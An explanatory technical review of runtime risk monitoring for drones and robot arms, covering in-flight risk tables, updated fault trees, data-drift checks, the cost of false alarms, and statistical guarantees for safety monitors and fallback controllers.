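Cummings, Ancel and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Risk Informed Operational Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, use the same kind of casualty calculation to plan routes before take-off. For a simulated inspection of the Golden Gate Bridge, they moved the outbound route away from a busy park so that it passed over buildings and then water. This reduced the accumulated risk, more in summer than in winter, and the stretch over water added none. They calculate the total by summing the probability that a crash would cause a casualty at every 10 metres of the route. The total can be used to compare routes, but it omits the probability that the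 drone fails.

### From a risk rating to a command

A later version runs on the drone itself and chooses an action. Ancel, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, installed it on a drone with eight motors. About once a second, a larger Bayesian network estimates the probability of losing control from the condition of the motors, battery and autopilot and from the wind. NASA's experts set the probabilities in its loss-of-control table by hand. The software then looks up the action in this table, where "return" means flying to the launch site or another assigned landing place:

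| Probability of losing control | Under 25% chance of a casualty in a crash | 25% to 50% | 50% to 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once |
| 10% to 50% | Continue | Return | Return | Land at once |
| 1% to 10% | Continue | Return | Return | Return |
| Under 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Ask the operator or continue |

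Other hazards have fixed responses. The drone lands at once if it loses navigation, returns if it loses the pilot's control link, and hovers if it comes too close to an obstacle. When several hazards occur together, landing takes priority over returning, and returning over hovering.

The broad bands can put risks in the wrong order. A drone with a 49% probability of losing control and a 24% probability of causing a casualty if it crashes is allowed to continue, although the combined probability of a casualty is about 12%. A drone for which these two probabilities are 1% and 25% must return, although its combined probability is 0.25%.

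*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 test flights. In the first 61, the software only recorded the actions it would have taken. In the other 54, which ended in October 2023, it controlled the autopilot. The test range had no buildings or people, so the experimenters added virtual ones to the software's map. Rather than risk losing the drone by damaging its motors or autopilot, they entered a constant high wind, which fixed the probability of losing control at 10% or more. The software's response then depended only on the virtual population below. After each response, a pilot flew the drone past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight.

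These flights tested whether the software could recognise a programmed hazard and trigger the intended manoeuvre on a real drone. They could not test the failure or casualty probabilities, or whether the manoeuvres would have reduced harm.

### SafeDrones: updating the fault tree in flight

An ordinary fault tree gives each basic event a fixed probability. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) replaces some of these events with small models that take the drone's sensor readings as input.

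The propulsion model is a Markov model whose states describe which motors work. Suppose that a six-motor drone can fly with any five motors but not with four, and that each motor fails at a rate λ of 0.001 per hour. With all six working, the probability of a crash in a flight of length t is about 15λ²t², or 4 in a million for half an hour. If the sensors report a dead motor, the software moves to the five-motor state. The probability of a crash in the next half-hour is then about 5λt, or 1 in 400. On real drones, the position of the dead motor also affects whether the others can keep the drone under control. The software's documentation page *Propulsion-system reliability* therefore specifies the state of every motor, in physical order, as an input.

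The battery model is also a Markov model. It divides the charge into four bands, so the estimated probability jumps when the charge crosses from one band to the next. The processor model uses the Arrhenius equation, which relates lifetime to temperature:

lifetime at T = lifetime at T₀ / e^((E/k)(1/T₀ − 1/T))

Temperatures are in kelvins, E is an activation energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. With the paper's values, a processor that lasts 1,000 hours on average at 29 °C would last about 340 hours at 60 °C.

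If any one of these failures brings the drone down and they are independent, the fault tree combines them as

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(propulsion)) × (1 − P(battery)) × (1 − P(processor))

The published tree assumes that temperature affects only the processor, so it leaves out heat as a shared cause of failure.

Aslansefat and colleagues tested the software with telemetry from a four-motor drone that inspects power lines. The drone was to make an emergency landing once the estimated failure probability exceeded 0.9. Without faults, it completed the 750-second inspection with the estimate below 0.9. They then simulated a battery fault, which cut the charge from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds, and an overheating processor after 400 seconds. The estimate passed 0.9 after 500 seconds.

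That threshold is very high if the number really is the probability of a crash. Over the city district in the first example, a 0.9 probability of a crash would mean 0.007 expected deaths, as many as in 9,000 hours of normal flying. The number is also hard to interpret because the paper gives failure rates without units and the length of the fault-free mission as both 750 seconds and about 800 hours. Aslansefat and colleagues say safety experts should set the threshold, which may vary with the mission and the time needed to land.

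They also assume perfect fault detection. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, a paper from August 2026, gives a simple formula for what happens when detection is imperfect:

hazard rate ≈ fault rate × (1 − share of faults caught) + failure rate of the monitor's hardware

The paper's target is less than one hazardous failure in 10 million flight hours. If faults occur once in 10,000 hours, the monitor has to catch more than 99.9% of them.

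### Flying on with a bad battery

*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeDrones to choose among several actions in search and rescue. SafeDrones rates each drone's reliability as high, medium or low. A ConSert, the type of certificate in the tractor and baler example, combines this rating with the accuracy of the drone's navigation. The drone may then continue, hold its position, return or land, or make an emergency landing. A drone in good condition can also take over tasks from the others.

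Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the battery fault at 250 seconds, this time caused by high temperature. Without the new software, the drone returned for a battery replacement, which took an estimated 60 seconds. With the software, it continued and finished its mission after about 510 seconds, just as the estimated failure probability reached 0.9. They report an availability of 91% with the software and 80% without it.

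The gain in availability came from flying for more than four minutes with a faulty battery. Availability does not measure harm, so the test cannot show that this was the safer choice. Continuing to fly might be reasonable over an empty search area when a missing person needs help quickly, but turning back or landing could be much better over a city.

### SafeML: comparing present inputs with the training data

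A drone with sound motors can still misread what its camera sees. SafeML, which checked images of road signs in the convoy study by Arshadizadeh and colleagues, can also look for this danger. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, introduced the method with several ways to measure how far a batch of recent inputs is from the training data. For a feature such as brightness, let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. One of the available measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two curves:

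D = maximum over x of |F_training(x) − F_recent(x)|

If 20% of the training images and 65% of the recent ones are darker than a certain level, and the gap is no larger at any other brightness level, the distance D is 0.45. The system uses its classifier when D is small, and switches to another method or alerts a person when D is large. *Q-SafeML* (2025) reports that choosing the threshold remains difficult.

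The original paper also tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy from such distances, using artificial data and recorded network traffic. On one artificial data set, a combined measure gave 0.997 for a classifier whose lowest accuracy in ten rounds of testing was 0.996. But it gave 0.986 for another classifier whose lowest accuracy was 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

Adding SafeML to SafeDrones was still a plan in 2022. In the 2025 system, SafeML's output helps determine whether the drone can navigate by camera. The ConSert combines this with the reliability level. SafeML also contributes to an uncertainty score for detecting people. When this score exceeded 90% at high altitude, the drone descended. At the lower altitude, the score fell to about 75%, and Nikolaou and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy. A detector with that accuracy cannot have a 75% probability of error, so the score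 is not a calibrated probability. It can trigger a descent, but engineers could not multiply it by SafeDrones' failure probability. The paper gives no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the benefit of descending is unknown.

### Landing at once or flying home

Suppose a damaged drone has a crash rate of 0.5 per hour. It can land where it is in 30 seconds or fly home in ten minutes. A crash has a casualty area of 5 m², as before, while a controlled landing has a casualty area of only 0.2 m² because most people can step aside. In the first situation, the drone is over a crowded square with 0.1 people per square metre, and it can reach the river in ten seconds and follow it home. In the second, it is over a sports field as empty as the river, and its route home crosses the city district.

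| Situation | Action | Probability of a crash | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded square, river on the way home | Land at once | 0.4% | 0.022 |
| Crowded square, river on the way home | Fly home | 8% | 0.0007 |
| Empty field, city on the way home | Land at once | 0.4% | 0.000004 |
| Empty field, city on the way home | Fly home | 8% | 0.002 |

Over the square, landing at once is far less likely to end in a crash, but the expected casualties are about 30 times as high. Over the field, landing lowers both the probability of a crash and the expected casualties. A threshold on failure probability alone would lead to the same action in both places.

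NASA's table includes the people below only as potential victims of a crash. It has no entry for the harm from a controlled landing or for the people along the way home. If its first column refers to the chance of a crash on the way home, the table gives the right answer over the square, but over the field it would let the drone continue towards the city. If worse damage raised that chance to 50%, the table would require the drone to land in the crowded square, with 0.036 expected casualties, compared with 0.006 for flying home along the river.

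A fuller comparison would include the risk of conflict with other aircraft. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) plans emergency descents that limit both this risk and the risk to people on the ground. Its search method found the path with lower ground risk in 559 cases, and a simpler method that joins arcs and straight lines found it in 367.

The drone's position may also be uncertain. *Who Can Safely Wait?* (2026) adds up the population of the whole region the drone could have reached since its last report. The same communication delay is therefore rated as riskier near a crowd than over empty land.

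Landing at once also requires a suitable place. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) let an AI model that interprets images choose emergency landing sites in 20 runs. The drone landed on a safe surface, always an open rooftop, in 15 runs, on a cluttered roof in two, and on a highway in two. In the remaining run, the model rejected safe sites until time ran out, at one point because it mistook pipes on a clear roof for birds it should protect. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. A decision manager that assumed every controlled landing would end on a clear surface would underestimate the harm from landing at once.

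## RESCUE: whether acting on a robot's alarm helps

If a drone lands after an alarm, nobody can observe what would have happened had it flown on, so nobody can be sure whether the landing prevented a crash or was unnecessary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns against counting an alarm as false just because the intervention worked. In a simulator, however, experimenters can return to the moment of the alarm and try each response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robot arms. They asked whether intervening at the alarm would have led to a better outcome, after accounting for the drawbacks of intervening.

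### Replaying the same moment

The robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The experiment tests two such models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on the LIBERO-Spatial object-handling tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. An attempt fails if the robot has not finished after 220 steps. In the main tests, each model attempted 481 task variants. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 and π0.5 failed 55.

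During each attempt, the software saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. It then replayed the rest of the attempt from saved states with small random disturbances, 4 times at first and 16 times where the result was close. In some replays the model continued. In others, the arm first followed a scripted recovery. It paused, sometimes lowered and released its grip, and drew back, and then the model resumed. The experiment consisted of 1,562 attempts and 128,340 replays.

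Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also considered a third response, which was to stop the attempt, reset and start again. They calculated its cost from the recorded attempts.

### The last moment for recovery

The recoverability horizon is the last saved moment from which an available response still has at least a 50% chance of success. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so two successes in four replays are not enough. The table shows how many failed attempts had any such moment:

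| Model | Failed attempts | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate movement noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong movement noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The same script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in one setting and reduced it in two others, so an alarm's value depends on the response it triggers.

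For OpenVLA-OFT without the added noise, the median horizon was step 44 if the model continued and step 64 if the script took over. When the robot later dropped an object, the horizon for continuing came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A detector that reacts to the drop would be too late for the model to recover by itself.

When the response to an alarm was to continue, every real detector raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon, counting only failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. But a randomly timed alarm would also come after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so late alarms alone do not prove that a detector's timing is poor.

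Simplex designs calculate recoverability from a model of the machine's motion. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) requires that model to be accurate only for the recovery mode. The replays in RESCUE need no such model, but their results apply only to the tested responses, time limit and simulator.

### What a false alarm costs

The cost model sets a reset at 1 unit and a typical successful attempt at 0.1. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. Stopping a good attempt adds a reset and a whole new attempt. The two effects balance when the false-alarm rate is

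f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × S / X

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of those failures that trigger an alarm, S is the average reduction in loss from stopping a detected failure, and X is the extra loss from a false alarm.

One detector measured the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre between saved states. For OpenVLA-OFT, p was 0.137, d was 0.88, S was 0.090 and X was 1.24, which gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms took 0.084 more resets per completed task than never intervening, an increase of 28%.

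Even if a detector identified every failure at the first step, acting on its alarms would help only if its false-alarm rate were at most 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. Most attempts succeed, so even a small percentage of false alarms outweighs the time saved on the few failures.

### Good ranking and bad decisions

Suppose that a packing robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 would fail. Stopping a failing attempt saves 0.2 resets, and stopping a good one costs 1.2. Two invented detectors each report only "high risk" or "low risk", and the robot stops when the risk is high:

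| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts stopped | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Good attempts stopped | 45 of 900 | 2 of 900 |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.649 |
| Resets saved | 18 | 6 |
| Resets lost | 54 | 2.4 |
| Net result | 36 lost | 3.6 saved |

Detector A ranks attempts much better, but the robot would do better to ignore it. AUROC doesn't depend on how many attempts succeed or how much loss a false alarm causes, and an expected-loss rule needs both.

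The real detectors had the same problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set each detector's threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data. Their own version of the *SAFE* (2025) detector, which predicts failure from the model's internal values, averaged 26.5% false alarms on held-out tasks, and acting on its alarms added 0.50 resets per completed task. A detector that measured disagreement between repeated outputs of π0.5 had only 2.3% false alarms, but acting on its alarms still added an estimated 0.024 resets per completed task.

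The real detectors scored better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. On the cost measure, none of them did better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. The comparisons use overlapping data, so they are not independent tests.

Some of the good detection results were also an artefact of the 220-step limit. Every failure was a timeout, so failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones and gave the detectors more time to reach a high score. Attempt length alone gave an AUROC of 1. For the detector based on lack of movement, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the comparison used only an early part of each attempt. A timer that stopped the robot at step 168 did about as well as never intervening, and so did better than this detector.

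### When intervening could pay

Intervening helped more when failures were common. With the noisier versions of OpenVLA-OFT, acting on the SAFE-style detector's alarms lowered the cost in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 across the detectors, but neither response clearly lowered the cost in the main tests.

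The cost model assumes that a failure wastes time but breaks nothing. Suppose instead that every failed attempt causes damage unless an alarm stops it. With the published figures, the detector based on lack of movement would be worth using if the damage were worse than about 0.6 resets. The damage could easily exceed that for a robot that handles glass or works beside people. However, this detector's alarms came at step 133 on average, which might be after the damage. The simulations can't show whether the alarms would come in time, because the only failures in them are timeouts.

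### Limits on false alarms

Engineers often set an alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which ReSonAte's image detector also uses. They record successful runs, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that about 5% of these scores exceed. If new successful runs come from the same conditions, about 5% of them should trigger an alarm.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the limit does not cover successful runs in unfamiliar conditions and does not indicate how many failures the detector will catch. The limit also holds on average over possible calibration sets, so one particular set may give a higher rate.

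Raising an alarm only when two detectors agree can keep false alarms down, because the combination cannot raise more alarms than either detector alone. The combination used in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) caught 91% of failures. A variant that caught all of them raised false alarms very often.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also guarantees, with high probability, a minimum share of failures detected early. Such a guarantee requires examples of failures that resemble future ones. A threshold with both properties may not exist if the detector is poor.

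### Checking a safety certificate over time

Another kind of monitor checks whether a machine still behaves as its mathematical safety argument assumes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that approaches a target in steps of 0.01. According to the design model, the robot slips backwards in a quarter of steps and advances in the rest, so its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average. This average decrease proves that it will eventually arrive. On a steep slope, the robot may slip more often than the model predicts.

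The monitor bets on slips, much as ReSonAte's detector bets on strange images. For example, one stake multiplies the monitor's capital by 1.3 after each slip and by 0.9 after each forward step. This bet is fair if a quarter of steps are slips. If half are slips, a capital of 1 typically grows to 20 in about 40 steps. Raising the alarm when capital reaches 20 again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole run.

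Unlike the guarantee for image detectors, this one allows successive observations to depend on each other. It requires that:

- the monitor observes the machine's actual state at fixed intervals
- the next state depends on the past only through the present state
- the monitor can calculate in advance how far the certificate's value could fall before the next observation

The guarantee limits false alarms about the certificate, but a true alarm does not always mean the robot is in danger. For example, if the robot slips in 35% of steps at the steepest point, the certificate is wrong there, but the robot still advances by 0.003 per step on average and will reach the target. Giacobbe and colleagues test how quickly their monitors detect violations but do not guarantee detection.

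*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to learned barrier certificates, which assign each state a non-negative number. The number is at least 1 in unsafe states and must not rise on average. If it starts at 0.02, the machine has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe. The monitor checks for evidence that the number is rising on average.

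The false-alarm limit applies to one run at a time. With a limit of 5% per run, 20 independent runs could have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Engineers can make the monitor quicker to raise an alarm early in a run, but the false-alarm limit is then higher. In a test on a vision-language-action model, Cao and colleagues connected the alarms to a predefined intervention and found fewer unsafe runs. The added calculation time was 0.43 milliseconds per step.

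### Guarantees when the state is uncertain

Many systems let a learned planner propose an action and use a separate check to approve or reject it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that a low error rate per proposal is not enough if the planner may try again. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the check wrongly approves each one with probability 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. If the errors are fully correlated, so that the check approves either all the proposals or none, the chance stays at 5%.

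Their remedy is to calculate the whole set of permitted actions before considering any proposal. The software estimates a range of states that the machine could be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The planner can then choose freely within the set. Over a whole run, the probability of breaking the safety requirement is at most

Γ + Σε + η

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the estimated range, ε is the probability at each step that the software permits an action that is not safe throughout the range, and η is the probability that the design-time safety argument fails. That argument includes the claim that the fallback works.

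Because ε adds to the bound at every step, a value of just 0.01% contributes 60% in ten minutes at ten decisions a second. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation that always permits only safe actions for the given range, which makes ε zero. If Γ is 1% and η is 0.1%, the bound is then 1.1%.

The bound holds for any planner, even one replaced during the run, but only under strict conditions. The planner must have no other way to control the motors and must be unable to relax the check, for example by reporting high confidence. The estimated range must also remain reliable whatever the planner does. Thirteen separate 95% ranges, for instance, would contain all thirteen values only 51% of the time if their errors were independent.

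Wan and colleagues also prove that no check can compensate for missing information. Suppose that the delivery robot wants to drive past a parked van at normal speed. This is safe if nobody is behind the van and unsafe if a child is there. Let α be the probability that the check permits an unsafe action when the child is there, β the probability that it refuses normal speed when nobody is there, and δ the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any observation. Then

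α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the robot's observations are the same in both situations, δ is zero, and a check with α of 1% must refuse at least 99% of the time when the way is clear. If a partial view raises δ to 0.3, the check must still refuse at least 69% of the time. The robot can avoid the dilemma by passing slowly enough to be safe in both cases, or by stopping. Engineers could also remove the dangerous case in advance, for example with a fence.

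These results are proofs without an experiment, and they leave open how to calculate the safe actions for a real robot.

### Missed, late and false alarms together

A limit on false alarms has to be combined with other quantities before it says anything about accidents. Let q be the probability that a run would end in harm without intervention. For those runs, let m be the probability that the monitor misses the danger, l that the alarm comes too late, and r that the fallback fails despite a timely alarm. For the other runs, let f be the false-alarm rate and s the probability that an unnecessary fallback causes harm. Then

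probability of harm ≤ q(m + l + r) + (1 − q)fs

With invented values of 1% for q, 5% for m, 10% for l and 5% for r, the first term is 0.2%. If f is 5% and s is 1%, the second term adds 0.05%, so the monitor reduces the risk from 1% to at most 0.25%. But if an unnecessary fallback causes harm 20% of the time, as might happen when a car stops abruptly in fast traffic, the bound rises to 1.19%, and the monitor could make the machine more dangerous.

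A limit on missed alarms is harder to obtain than one on false alarms. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) guarantees recovery as long as the monitor misses no perception fault. Its limit on the probability of a miss is the sum of three terms: a chosen tolerance, 1/(n + 1) for n calibration examples, and a measure of how much conditions have changed since calibration. With a tolerance of 5% and 99 examples, the limit is 6% if conditions have not changed. In a new environment, the size of the third term may be unknown.

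Whether a rescue works also depends on delay. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, automate proofs that the decision manager checks the machine often enough and that the machine can return to a lower level of risk within a set time. For attack detectors, *OT-DETECT* (2026) proves that a higher alarm threshold tightens the bound on false alarms but weakens the guarantees on missed detections and delay.

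*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, shows the effect of acting on an alarm in simulated streams of 2,000 tasks. Halfway through each stream, the failure rate jumps from 2% to either 8% or 20%. After an alarm, the system hands the remaining tasks to a fallback that fails 1% of the time.

With the larger jump, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after an average of 55 tasks, and reduced failures from about 220 to 41 per stream. With the smaller jump, it raised an alarm in only 45% of streams, after an average of 490 tasks.

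Even in the successful case, the fallback could be a net loss. It handled about 945 tasks and prevented 179 failures, so it was worthwhile only if using it for one task did less harm than about 0.19 failures.

### Commands that doom the mission later

A monitor can also be accurate but measure the wrong risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulates a car that must pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget. The simulation injects faulty commands, such as one that makes the car skip a checkpoint. The car can follow such a command without colliding and still fail its mission.

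Their monitor predicts several steps of both the driving situation and the mission's progress. It rejects a command if either prediction breaks a requirement, and a fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Each arrangement ran 108 times:

| Monitor | Share of mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Driving risk, with a Simplex fallback | 0% | 44% |
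| Predicted driving risk | 0% | 48% |
| Present state of the mission | 41% | 44% |
| Predicted driving risk and mission progress | 59% | 73% |

The zeros for the driving monitors follow from the design of the test, because these monitors had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. In the fourth row, checking the present state of the mission detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, often because the alarm came after the mission's prospects had worsened. Predicting one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, compared with 72% for four steps. Going from four steps to eight made almost no difference.

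In a smaller test of 36 runs per arrangement, Tsai and Hariri used a learned controller to issue commands. The controller completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a driving-risk monitor and 75% with the mission monitor. The mission monitor checks for the kinds of faults they injected, so it might do less well against a fault that nobody had described in advance.

In the main test, 30 missions still failed with the mission monitor, and the fallback had come on in all of them. Detection was late or absent in only 9, while 24 involved a failure of driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car needs better recovery control and a way to replan its route, because slowing down in its lane often could not save the mission.
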